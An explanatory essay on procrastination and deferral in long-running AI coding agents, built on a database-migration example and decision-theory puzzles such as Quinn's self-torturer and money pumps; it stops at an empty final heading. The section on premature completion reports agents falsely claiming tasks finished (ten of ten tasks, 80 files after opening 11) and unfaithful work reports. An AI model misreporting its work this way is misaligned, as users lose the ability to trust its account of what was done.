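# Procrastination in long-horizon AI agents

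## What counts as procrastination in an artificial agent

A person procrastinates when they voluntarily delay something they intend to do, despite expecting the delay to leave them worse off. Psychologists treat procrastination as a failure of self-control, and economists as a result of how people weigh present burdens against later ones. Philosophers place it among the problems of dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes these as cases where a series of choices serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. This description can also fit a computer program that makes a long series of choices as it works toward a goal for many hours. The program can keep putting off the step its goal depends on while each postponement looks reasonable.

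The agents in this report are built on large language models, AI models that learn from large amounts of text to perform language tasks. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run or a change to a file. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the action and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next action, and this repeats until the work ends. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, scaffolding helps agents make plans, remember details and pursue goals with much less human oversight. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the model from the harness because the same model completes longer tasks in a better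 harness, so the cause of a failure on a long task may be in either.

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A task that takes many hours produces more text than fits. The scaffold then gets a summary of the conversation and starts a new context window from it, or the agent keeps notes in a file and rereads them later. Long work may also run over several sessions, which are continuous stretches of interaction between the agent and the user or program directing it. The agent loses anything the scaffold does not carry over from one session to the next.

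An agent's plan is a list of intended steps. It is often a to-do list in the context window or a notes file, and the agent can usually rewrite it. A discount function is a rule that gives a reward or a cost less weight the further off it is. If the rule takes off a tenth per session, ten hours of work count as ten in the current session, nine in the next and 8.1 in the one after that. In a language-model agent, the function is usually a description of the agent's choices rather than a rule written into its code.

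Deferral, the machine counterpart of procrastination, means putting off an action that the agent's own goal calls for while the agent keeps the goal.

### A ten-hour migration

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of an online shop, and the user tells it to move the shop's data from an old database to a new one. Programmers call such a move a migration. It takes 10 hours of work whenever the agent does it. Until then, every session brings some feature that the old database does not support, and the agent spends 1 hour on a workaround that will be useless after the migration. If the agent delays n times, the total cost is

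10 + n hours.

Starting the migration at once takes the least work, 10 hours in total. Each delay adds an hour, so twenty delays raise the total to 30 hours, two thirds of which is waste. But at each session, the agent chooses only between starting ten hours of work and spending one hour on a workaround that leaves the migration for next time. Because that hour is always small beside the job it postpones, an agent that gives even modest extra weight to present work will delay every time.

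The structure comes from a story that the economist George Akerlof told about himself. He had to post a parcel, and every day he resolved to post it the next day. It left months later, when a friend offered to send it with a larger shipment. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) puts the story into symbols. Posting the parcel takes a one-time effort c, and each day before it arrives adds a loss of x, because nobody can use its contents. With h days in transit, posting on day t brings the total to c + (t + h)x, which is lowest on day one. In the migration, c is 10 hours and x is 1 hour.

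The example must stipulate that the user requires the migration. Otherwise, an agent with fewer than ten sessions left would do better to keep using the workarounds, and delay would not be a fault. Current systems are also easily capable of the job. *Your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites measurements by the research group METR in which leading models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 17 hours.

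### The four criteria

In *Overcoming Procrastination through Planning*, Wieber and Gollwitzer hold that a delay counts as procrastination only if the person has committed to the goal, has the opportunity to act on it, expects to be worse off later because of the delay, and voluntarily decides to put the action off. In their example, a student who has not read a book chapter procrastinated if she intended to read it, had the book and enough time, knew that not reading it endangered her course credit, and decided to read it later. Someone who sees only the unread chapter cannot tell whether she procrastinated. Procrastination can also begin after the work has started. A student who breaks off halfway through a thesis outline to check e-mail meets the same criteria, and so would an agent that moves three tables in a database migration and then turns to something easier.

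The opportunity criterion applies to a machine just as it does to a person, and is easier to check. The record of a run will normally show whether the agent had write access to the database, working tools and enough budget.

An agent's delay can be voluntary in a limited sense. The philosophers Heath and Anderson stress in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* that a procrastinator never loses intentional control. Someone who leaves the dishes in the sink is choosing not to wash them, unlike someone who acts while drunk or in a rage. Similarly, an agent's delay counts as voluntary if it could have worked on the migration but selected another action. A delay caused by a crash or an interruption by the user does not count. We can apply this test without deciding whether the agent has a will.

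Commitment is harder to establish, because a language model's statement that it will do the migration next session is little evidence that it is committed to doing it. One possible behavioural substitute is goal-directedness, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a model's propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The method estimates each model's capabilities separately, from subtasks, to avoid mistaking inability for unwillingness. Even after accounting for capability, most models were not fully goal-directed.

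Used as a stand-in for commitment, though, this measure would class every procrastinator as weakly committed, because a procrastinator could act on a goal and does not. Wieber and Gollwitzer report that procrastinators do not seem to differ from other people in their intention to pursue a goal, but they less often act on that intention. Better signs that an agent has kept a goal would be that it copies the migration from one to-do list to the next, avoids changes that would rule the migration out, and does it promptly once it takes little effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes that decode multi-step plans from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Probes of this kind might one day show whether a postponed migration is still part of the plan.

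The expectation of being worse off needs a substitute for two reasons. First, it is unclear that anything is good or bad for an agent, so "worse off" has to mean worse as measured by its goal, in this case hours of work. Second, agents forecast badly, so what they write about the harm from a delay is weak evidence. In *Your agents are not time aware*, two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, predicted their own running times. On successful runs, the model Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. Two earlier models overestimated their final scores by 20% on average, while Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own.

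Heath and Anderson's rival definition avoids this problem. They say a person procrastinates when she delays an unpleasant action, knows that the delay will make things worse, and has reason to believe that she will regret it. Whether she later regrets it is irrelevant, since unpleasant tasks sometimes go away by themselves. An outside evaluator can apply the same "has reason to believe" standard to whether an AI agent should have recognized that delay would make things worse. If the agent's notes record an hour of workarounds in every session, it had enough information to see that waiting wasted time, whatever it forecast. This test is looser than Wieber and Gollwitzer's, so it will count some agents as procrastinating even though they never concluded that delay was harmful. That seems acceptable for judging reliability, because the hours are lost either way.

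### Delays of other kinds

Heath and Anderson don't count a delay as procrastination if the task was put off for something more important or if the delay makes nothing worse. If the shop's payment system fails, the agent should repair it and leave the migration for later.

Waiting for information is also justified when the information could change the action and its expected benefit outweighs the delay. Suppose the user will decide at the next session whether to change the layout of the new database, and a change would mean redoing the whole migration. If the probability of a change is p, migrating now takes 10 hours plus an expected 10p hours of repeated work, while waiting one session takes 11 hours in total. Waiting takes less expected time whenever p is above 0.1, so even a fairly unlikely change can justify one delay, but not a second one after the user has decided.

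An agent can also benefit from delay for strategic reasons. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study games in which several agents must together perform a burdensome labour action a set number of times before a deadline. Each agent wants the task finished but wants to contribute little, and rational agents tend to hold back their labour. The title calls this procrastination, but it does not meet Wieber and Gollwitzer's criteria, because an agent that delays to spare itself work expects to gain from the delay.

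Inability removes the opportunity to act, but it is hard to distinguish from giving up. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to test this distinction. They took 102 software repair tasks that an agent can solve and set up twelve conditions that interfere with them. In six, the agent needs outside help to make progress, for example because it can read the source folder but not change it. Three block the tests but still let the agent edit the code, two are faults that clear when the agent tries again, and in the last the reported bug is already gone. For every lasting fault, fixed rules mark the step at which the agent has seen enough to know its situation. With the read-only folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and have either checked who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions.

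In the migration, this distinguishes an agent that lacks the password to the new database from one that puts the job off after a single failed connection instead of retrying. If only a human can supply the password, the agent needs to ask for it, and putting off that request is also deferral. In about a third of the runs that needed outside help, the agent used up its whole budget instead of stopping, although some of these agents may not have realized from what they had seen that they needed help.

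Forgetting is not procrastination either, because it involves no decision to postpone anything. Wieber and Gollwitzer give the example of a person who does not remember to take prescribed medicine. The same is true of failing to notice a good opportunity. An agent can forget when a summary of a long conversation drops a detail whose importance only becomes apparent later, a risk that Anthropic warns about. A simple test is to put the instruction back into the context window. An agent that had forgotten the task should then start it, while one that reads the reminder and schedules the work for the next session has deferred it.

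The remaining case is a change of goal. In Heath and Anderson's terms, a person who drops an intention and never regrets it has merely changed her mind, whereas regret suggests that she held the same preference throughout. An agent's goal may change because the user cancels the migration, or because of goal drift, in which the agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal it was given. In both cases the agent no longer treats the migration as something to do, so its delays are no longer deferral. This boundary is less clear for agents that work in separate sessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inconsistent choices may be inevitable in someone so fragmented over time that no lasting concerns remain, and an agent that carries nothing over between sessions comes close to that condition. A goal written in a file that every session reads gives such an agent a lasting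 concern, which it can then serve badly.

### Abandonment and premature completion

Akerlof's parcel eventually arrived, though needlessly late. Kleinberg and Oren contrast this with abandonment, in which an agent does part of the work needed to reach a goal and then stops without reaching it. An agent that spends four hours moving tables and then leaves the job for good has abandoned the migration, wasting the four hours and leaving the shop's data in two places. Abandonment can be the right decision if the remaining work turns out to be much larger than anyone thought. It should be grouped with procrastination when nothing has changed except that the agent has come closer to the most demanding part.

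Premature completion means declaring a task finished when it is not. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a closely related fault, premature termination, as stopping before the required end conditions hold. A checker can test for this by comparing the agent's last output with the conditions in its instructions. In premature completion, the agent also falsely reports that it has finished. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported ten out of ten tasks complete when a developer asked for a full check. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a case in which an agent reported 80 files done after opening 11.

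*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) observes that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and a finished one inaccurately. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. An agent that defers a database migration leaves it on the to-do list, where the next session can find it, but if the agent declares the migration complete, the task comes off the list and later sessions will build on a database that does not exist.

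### Routes to deferral

The record of a run may show twenty workarounds and no migration. Agents with quite different defects, or with none, could produce that record, and the agent in the example could do so in at least six ways.

- With cyclic preferences, the agent prefers one more delay at every session, yet prefers having migrated at the start to the outcome of all the delays together.
- With discount weights that change over time, the agent sincerely schedules the migration for the third session and ranks the options differently when the third session comes.
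- With a present bias, the agent counts this session's hours in full and multiplies all later hours by a number β below 1, so that ten hours next time look cheaper than ten hours now.
- With no deadline, no session is the last one in which the agent can act, and "next session" is always an available answer.
- With trust in a successor, the agent leaves the migration to the instance that will run the next session, and that instance leaves it to the one after.
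- With constant replanning, the agent draws up a new plan at every session, and each new plan puts some smaller job first.

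## The self-torturer and cyclic preferences

An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers B to A and C to B, yet prefers A to C. In the database migration, such an agent can keep the same preferences from the first session to the last and still defer. The best-known example is from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

### Quinn's device

Quinn's self-torturer is a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and the steps are so small that he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes. The dial then goes back to where it was, and he either leaves it there or advances it by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he may never turn the dial down.

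Settings that are far apart do feel different, and the high ones are so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. If he advances every week, he reaches 1000 after just over nineteen years, with $10 million. White (2015) argues in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that a thousand such tiny steps can ruin the man's life even if the pain is never very intense, because it never stops.

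Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The self-torturer cares only about money and comfort, and prefers more money and less pain.
2. He feels no difference in comfort between any setting n and the next one, n + 1.
3. Each advance brings $10,000. So for every n from 0 to 999, he prefers stopping at n + 1 to stopping at n.
4. He prefers stopping at 0 with no money to stopping at 1000 with $10 million.
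5. None of these preferences is unreasonable.
6. Each week he chooses whichever of the two available settings he prefers.
7. So he ends at 1000, which he likes less than the setting he started from, without having made an unreasonable choice on the way.

If "x > y" means that he prefers x to y, his preferences are

1000 > 999 > … > 2 > 1 > 0 > 1000.

The thousand preferences in step 3 form a chain from 1000 down to 0, and step 4 closes it into a loop. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If the self-torturer's preferences were transitive, he would prefer 2 to 0, because he prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. By the same reasoning, he would prefer 3 to 0, and eventually 1000 to 0. He actually prefers 0 to 1000, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst.

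A loop can be much shorter. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

White thinks the self-torturer should clearly advance a few times and stop before the pain gets too bad. It is hard to say which of his choices would be a mistake if he went on to the end. Standard rational choice theory describes a rational person's preferences by giving every outcome a number, and no set of numbers can represent a loop. On this view, the self-torturer is irrational and should reconsider his preferences. Critics of the theory reply that he doesn't seem irrational, since plenty of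 people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and few would accept lifelong agony for any sum.

### Steps too small to feel

The first premise to be challenged was that the self-torturer never feels a difference between adjacent settings. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, add a trial period to the story. The self-torturer tries the settings in different orders, describes each as, for example, "slightly painful" or "moderately painful", and is then told how often he used each description at each setting. His descriptions of settings 0 and 1000 differ, so the frequencies must change between at least one pair of adjacent settings. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one up 96% of the time, and call them "moderately painful" otherwise. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that this is evidence of more pain at the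 higher setting, and that someone who cares about pain should take it into account.

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), go further and find a contradiction in the story. The self-torturer feels no discomfort at 0. If every setting feels the same as the one before it, he also feels no discomfort at 1, at 2, or at 1000, where he is supposed to be in agony. Making the steps smaller doesn't remove the contradiction. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare him to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Even if the voltage rises in tiny steps, one of them will move the display from 0 to 1.

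They do allow that two neighbouring settings can be indistinguishable when he compares them only with each other. Suppose that when he comes straight from 0, he reports "great pain" on 51% of occasions at setting 750 and on 49% at 751, and "very great pain" the rest of the time. When he switches back and forth between 750 and 751, the difference disappears, and he gives each report half the time at both settings. If he spent a week comparing neighbouring settings this way, his honest reports would show no difference between them.

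Quinn hoped for increments so small that the self-torturer could not detect them even by comparing adjacent settings with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), defend his puzzle but concede that not every increment can be this small. Suppose any two adjacent settings feel the same and compare alike with every other setting. Setting 2 feels the same as 3, so 1 must also feel the same as 3. Repeating the argument makes 1 feel the same as 1000, which it does not. At least one step on the dial therefore makes a difference that the self-torturer could detect indirectly.

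Tenenbaum and Raffman question whether the self-torturer has to care how he would describe his discomfort on other occasions. He may care only about how he feels now, and those descriptions don't show that he feels any difference now. That reply seems weak for a device he will wear for life. In an example from Voorhoeve and Binmore, the probability of slight discomfort at any given time is 0.18 at setting 10 and 0.19 at setting 11. For someone with thirty years to live, the increase adds about 110 days of slight discomfort. He might well accept that for $10,000, but he would be giving something up.

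### Steps that make a slight difference

The puzzle and its loop of preferences arise even if each increase in pain is perceptible. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is just as reasonable to accept a large sum for a slight increase in pain, whatever the current level, and still prefer poverty to sustained agony.

Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute cyclic preferences to a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. Someone comparing two options with several features first checks whether one option is better in every respect. If neither is, the person looks for a feature on which the options are similar, ignores it, and decides by the feature on which they differ. If that also fails, the person uses some other rule.

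An employer is comparing three job applicants, X, Y and Z, who score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. The employer puts intelligence first but treats a one-point difference as no difference. X and Y therefore count as equally intelligent, so the employer picks X for experience, and picks Y over Z for the same reason. But Z scores two points higher than X for intelligence, so the employer picks Z over X. The psychologist Amos Tversky used sequences like this one to produce cyclic preferences in experimental subjects. The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle in the same way, because he ignores pain when he compares neighbouring settings, but pain decides his choice between 0 and 1000.

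The shortcut saves effort and does little harm in most situations, so Voorhoeve and Binmore don't call it irrational in general. They think a rational person would drop it after seeing that it leads to cyclic preferences here. The self-torturer could instead compare every setting directly with 0 and put a dollar value on the difference. For example, he might want $60,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 11, and might pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 749. Preferences that follow these values can't form a loop, because each setting has a single value.

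Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this diagnosis. People recognize many biases as mistakes once someone explains them, but the self-torturer can understand his loop perfectly and still not know which preference to revise. His preferences are his basic attitudes to trading pain for money, not estimates of some further quantity that he might have got wrong. The evidence from Tversky's subjects is mixed. They typically said that they must have made a mistake somewhere, but Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that such people might still feel drawn to the same choices again.

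If a single number can measure how good it is to stop at each setting, the number for 1000 is lower than the number for 0, so at least one step must have lowered it and was not worth the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman write that the self-torturer might want to pay everything back before he reaches a step that isn't worth taking. This is impossible if such a number exists, because it cannot fall below its starting value until some step lowers it. Their defence therefore needs the stronger claim that no such measure captures his preferences.

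Tenenbaum and Raffman support it with the case of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as one of the dial's settings. Trustworthy researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 to take an injection that will worsen his pain by an amount he cannot notice. Surely Barry may accept, and perhaps he should. But if some step on the dial is a bad bargain, it must also be a bad bargain for Barry, even though he faces only that step. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a good theory must let people take any such step in isolation but require them to stop somewhere in the series, a principle they call Non-Segmentation. Defenders of the standard theory have to reject this principle and say that at some level of pain Barry should refuse.

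Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking as a harder case. Suppose each cigarette has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of starting a fatal cancer. Smoking 50,000 of them, about seven years at a pack a day, then carries a risk above 99%. No damage builds up, so the smoker faces the same choice each time. If one cigarette is worth its risk, so is every other. For someone with stable preferences, the standard theory therefore seems to permit only smoking every cigarette or smoking none. Yet a person who smokes a few and then quits does not look irrational.

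Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), defends the standard theory by comparing the puzzle to the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but five grains are not a heap. Most philosophers conclude that "one grain never makes the difference" is false, although nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Elson argues that "one more step is always worth $10,000" is likewise false, because some step isn't worth it, though it is vague which one. He admits that neither he nor anyone else has fully explained the version with truly imperceptible steps.

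Elson's other example, which he takes from Richard Tuck, is closer to procrastination. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills, before nightfall. One stone can't make the difference between a cairn and a scattering, so he loses nothing by resting a few minutes before he fetches the first. The same is true of the next few minutes, and he never starts. Elson then makes the case precise by supposing that a cairn takes exactly fifteen stones, each stone takes half an hour, and there are ten hours of daylight. The shepherd can now rest for two and a half hours, but if he rests any longer, he can't finish the cairn. When nobody knows exactly how many stones make a cairn, one of his delays still makes it impossible to finish, but he can't tell which.

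### The money pump

The usual argument against cyclic preferences, the money-pump argument, is older than Quinn's puzzle. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it with a university dean. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges she has her original offer back and has lost $60, and the dean can begin again.

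A candidate who knows the dean's whole scheme can avoid this. She sees that if she gave up the assistant professorship for the associate one, she would then pay to exchange that for the full professorship. She would end up with her original contract and less money, so she keeps the assistant professorship.

Gustafsson answers with a scheme that works even on a candidate who plans ahead. The dean makes up to three offers and stops once she accepts one. The first is to keep her full professorship for a small fee, the second is to exchange it for an associate professorship, and the third is to exchange it for an assistant professorship. Reasoning backwards, she knows that she would accept the third offer if she reached it. She would therefore accept the second, since she prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one. Refusing to pay the fee thus means becoming an associate professor.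 She prefers the full professorship minus a small fee, so she pays, although she could have kept her contract without paying by refusing all three offers.

The self-torturer pays nobody and can never return to 0, so he cannot end up back where he began with less money. He ends up rich and in pain. His case would become a money pump if, at 1000, he could reset the dial by handing back the $10 million plus a premium. By Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, he would willingly pay the premium, and with unchanged preferences he would then start advancing again. Quinn's rules exclude paying to reset. In *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Andreou concludes that the case needs its own explanation of why the self-torturer should not always follow his preference between the two settings before him.

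Andreou also doubts that money pumps show cyclic preferences to be irrational. In her view, they show that an agent should not always follow its preferences among its current options, even if it is fully informed and cannot get rid of those preferences. The candidate loses $60 because her preferences are cyclic and she acts on each one in turn. If she sometimes declined to act on one, she would keep her money even though her preferences would still be cyclic.

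Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that only the options still open to an agent should affect its choice. If so, the candidate who pays the fee has chosen correctly given her preferences, so the preferences themselves must be at fault. Someone who thinks that an earlier plan, or an option no longer available, can be a reason to refuse a preferred trade will agree with Andreou. Other philosophers have tried to avoid this dispute with a version of the money-pump argument that needs only a single choice. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that this version faces objections parallel to those against the original.

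### Incomplete preferences and Abraham

An agent without cyclic preferences can do itself similar harm if its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it has options it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay has no preference between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. If she thought them equally good, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday. It doesn't, so she has not ranked the two options or judged them equal.

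Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, applies this idea to the biblical story of Abraham. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Obeying would show submission to God, while disobeying would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, so Abraham is permitted to set out. At the foot of the mountain he is also permitted to turn back, because saving Isaac is still neither better nor worse than sacrificing him. But Broome calls turning back "definitely worse than never having set out at all", since the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son. Two permitted choices therefore lead Abraham to a worse outcome than one he could have had.

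Broome denies that deciding to do something creates a reason to do it, because a person could then make an unjustified act obligatory merely by deciding to do it. On this view, Abraham's decision to obey does not itself give him a reason to go through with it.

Gustafsson describes a trade with the same structure. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange trades the apple for the orange, then pays a small amount to trade the orange back for the same apple. The trader might equally well have kept the orange, so an exploiter can't rely on getting the money. The self-torturer prefers another advance every week, whereas Abraham's preferences only permit him to turn back. Incomplete preferences therefore allow a loss but don't force it. Andreou (2023, *Disorderly Preferences*) thinks incomplete preferences can be defended in much the same way as cyclic ones.

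For a coding agent, the corresponding failure is abandoning work partway. Suppose the agent can't rank a faster new database against an old one that has proved reliable. It is then permissible for the agent to start the migration, and also to return to the old database after four hours of work, even though it has learned nothing new. If it does both, the shop still uses the old database and the agent has wasted four hours.

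### A codebase and its shortcuts

Suppose the user now asks the agent to keep the shop's code maintainable while adding features, a goal with no clear end point. For each new feature, the agent can build on existing code properly or copy a block and change a few lines. Copying saves 20 minutes but adds 10 seconds to every later change, because the agent has one more block to check. The agent weighs 10 seconds against 20 minutes, copies the block, and leaves the tidying for another session.

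After a thousand features, the copying has saved about 333 hours but added nearly 1,390 hours of extra checking. Each further change now takes almost three hours longer than it would in tidy code. The user would gladly give up all the time saved to return to the original code.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's diagnosis fits these figures well. The agent treated 10 seconds as nothing and did not multiply it by the number of changes to come. A shortcut saves time overall only if fewer than 120 changes follow it, so most of the thousand shortcuts were mistakes when the agent took them. An agent that knew the figure could have worked this out at the start.

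In practice nobody has the figure, and "maintainable" has no exact boundary. Before each shortcut, the agent can plausibly write in its notes that the code will still be maintainable afterwards. Tenenbaum and Raffman think most human projects are similarly vague. Their example is writing a book, where no single afternoon's work is necessary for finishing. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell doubts this in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016). He finds it strange to aim at a vague level of sufficiency, and regards an interest in avoiding pain as a matter of degree.

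The agent's instructions can determine which of these descriptions fits. If the goal is only to keep the code above some standard, an agent that judges that the standard can no longer be met has no further reason to tidy up. If the goal is to make the code as easy to maintain as possible, every shortcut makes the code worse by that measure, however many came before.

The agent's memory matters too. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets every earlier step and has no reason to expect another. He seems rational in taking the money each time, even though he ends in the same agony. A coding agent whose scaffold carries nothing over between sessions is in the same position, because it sees one copied block of code and not the series of shortcuts it belongs to. An agent whose notes list three hundred earlier shortcuts has the information that the amnesiac lacks.

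## Answers to the self-torturer

An agent that remembers its earlier steps still needs a rule for using that knowledge. Most philosophers who take the self-torturer's preferences as given think he should advance for a while and then stop. White points out that they need to explain both what is wrong with advancing to setting 1000 and how the self-torturer can reasonably refuse any particular advance.

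The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, as Andreou reports, argues that a self-torturer whose preferences really are cyclic should go to the maximum, because staying at any setting would leave him worse off than moving to the next. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer also has an attitude to the series as a whole. If he could pick any one of the 1,001 settings at the start, he would never pick the last.

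The self-torturer cannot pick a best setting, because his preferences form a loop, so he prefers some other setting to each one. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, notes that a theory permitting only options to which he prefers no alternative would therefore forbid him to stop anywhere.

To compare the proposed answers, suppose the self-torturer has reached setting 400. In the trial periods he compared settings fifty apart and found that he prefers 400 to 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 350. He likes 450 less than at least one of those lower settings. As always, he prefers 401 to 400. This example adapts an illustration by White in which the last good setting is 300.

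### A stopping point chosen in advance

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn argues that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. As White explains the view, a person should keep to a reasonable strategy if, when he adopted it, he correctly anticipated everything that has happened since, including his later preferences. He may abandon it only if he gets new information. If the self-torturer planned to stop at 400, he should stop there, because he knew from the start that he would prefer 401 once he reached 400. If he then learned that the device was damaging his heart, he could make a new plan.

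The philosopher Erik Carlson worked out where such a plan should stop. If the self-torturer can compare every pair of settings, he should plan to stop at the highest one that he prefers to all the lower ones. If some pairs are too close for him to compare, he should compare settings at regular intervals, using the smallest interval that shows a definite reversal in his preferences. In the example, intervals of fifty give a stopping point of 400, but another interval might give a slightly different one. MacIntosh suggests picking a number at random from a range that is clearly safe.

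Since the exact number is partly arbitrary, it is hard to see why the self-torturer should stick to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine one who plans to stop at 25 but, when she gets there, decides to stop at 26. She has more money than she planned, can't feel the difference, and is still at an acceptable setting, so it is not obvious that she is irrational. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that someone who abandons the plan once should expect to continue to 1000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for a rational person to expect this, since she can still stop at any later setting.

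Their reply is convincing for a person with ordinary self-control, but less so for an artificial agent. If a language model raises its own limit because one more step looks worthwhile, it will probably have the same reason to raise the limit again at the next step, because the model is the same and its notes have barely changed.

### A standard for the whole course

Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own answer on vague projects such as writing a book. In their example, an author puts down the newspaper and goes back to work. Reading one more article would not have stopped her from finishing the book, but she would never have finished it if she had read on every time she felt like it. They argue that such a project requires her to work often enough over the whole period to produce an acceptable book, and permits her to work on it at any given moment even if something else would be slightly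 better just then.

The self-torturer has two projects of this kind, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. To make money he must accept some offers, and to avoid pain he must refuse at some point. At setting 400, he can rationally stop or go on to 401, as long as he eventually stops with an acceptable combination of money and pain. If he ends up at 1000, his course of action as a whole was irrational even though no single advance was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality.

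The theory also lets Barry, the man with back pain, accept his single offer of $100,000. He faces no series of choices for his project to govern, so he has no reason to refuse. If researchers all over his university were making similar offers, he could refuse this one.

Some long tasks are not vague projects, because they have a definite last chance to act. Someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and passes seven shops can skip the first six, but must then stop at the seventh. Similarly, if the user sets a firm deadline for the database migration, there is a last session at which the agent can start and still finish, and delaying then is a definite mistake. Keeping a shop's code maintainable is a vague project because it has no such session.

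A critic may ask how the self-torturer can know when to stop if he has no plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare him to someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never determines whether the memo gets finished, yet people often stop with enough time left, without any special technique. This is a fair description of people who manage their time well, but it gives no guidance to an agent that doesn't already stop in time.

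Elson thinks the special permissions are unnecessary. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject his comparison with the heap, because the self-torturer has to weigh each increase in pain against the money. Elson replies that the result of this weighing can be vague too. In his model with precise values, the money is worth 5 units per setting, while the total harm from the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The net benefit peaks at setting 10, and by setting 16 the self-torturer is worse off than at the start. If his values are vague, the peak widens into a zone, and he should stop anywhere inside it.

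This advice is close to Tenenbaum and Raffman's in practice, although the two sides still disagree about single offers such as Barry's.

### Acceptable and terrible outcomes

In Andreou's account, people compare options with each other and also judge an option on its own, for example as good, acceptable or terrible. The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, so they cannot rank 1000 last, but he can still judge that a life at 1000 would be terrible. Under Andreou's rule, he must not choose an option when he could have one from a better category, as long as his ranking of the categories is not itself a loop. She develops this view in *Choosing Well*, which builds on two decades of her articles (Adler 2025, *Chrisoula Andreou, Choosing Well*).

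If settings 400 and 401 are both acceptable, the rule allows the self-torturer to stop at 400 or advance to 401. It doesn't allow him to go past the last acceptable setting, because every setting after that falls in a worse category. Like Quinn, Andreou accepts that the self-torturer may rationally end up with an option that serves his preferences less well than another he could have had.

The difficulty is at the boundary between categories. Suppose 430 is the last acceptable setting. The rule forbids moving to 431, even though the self-torturer would feel no difference and would gain another $10,000. It would apparently also forbid the move for someone like Barry, who gets the offer only once.

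Raffman's work on colour, which Andreou finds plausible, suggests a reply. Two patches of colour can seem to belong to different categories when seen one at a time, but to the same category when seen side by side. If pain works the same way, Barry can compare two neighbouring levels, put them in the same category, and take the money. The self-torturer can judge 431 on its own, find it unacceptable, and stay at 430. But if he instead compares each new setting with the last, the two will always seem to belong together, and he will keep going.

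The debate over this answer is recent. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024) examines whether judgements by category can determine what is rational for someone with the self-torturer's preferences. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* raises questions on behalf of readers who sympathize with standard choice theory. Anyone who rejects that theory must explain what a fully rational self-torturer should do and why, and the paper credits Andreou with a systematic response to this problem.

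### The plan he should have made

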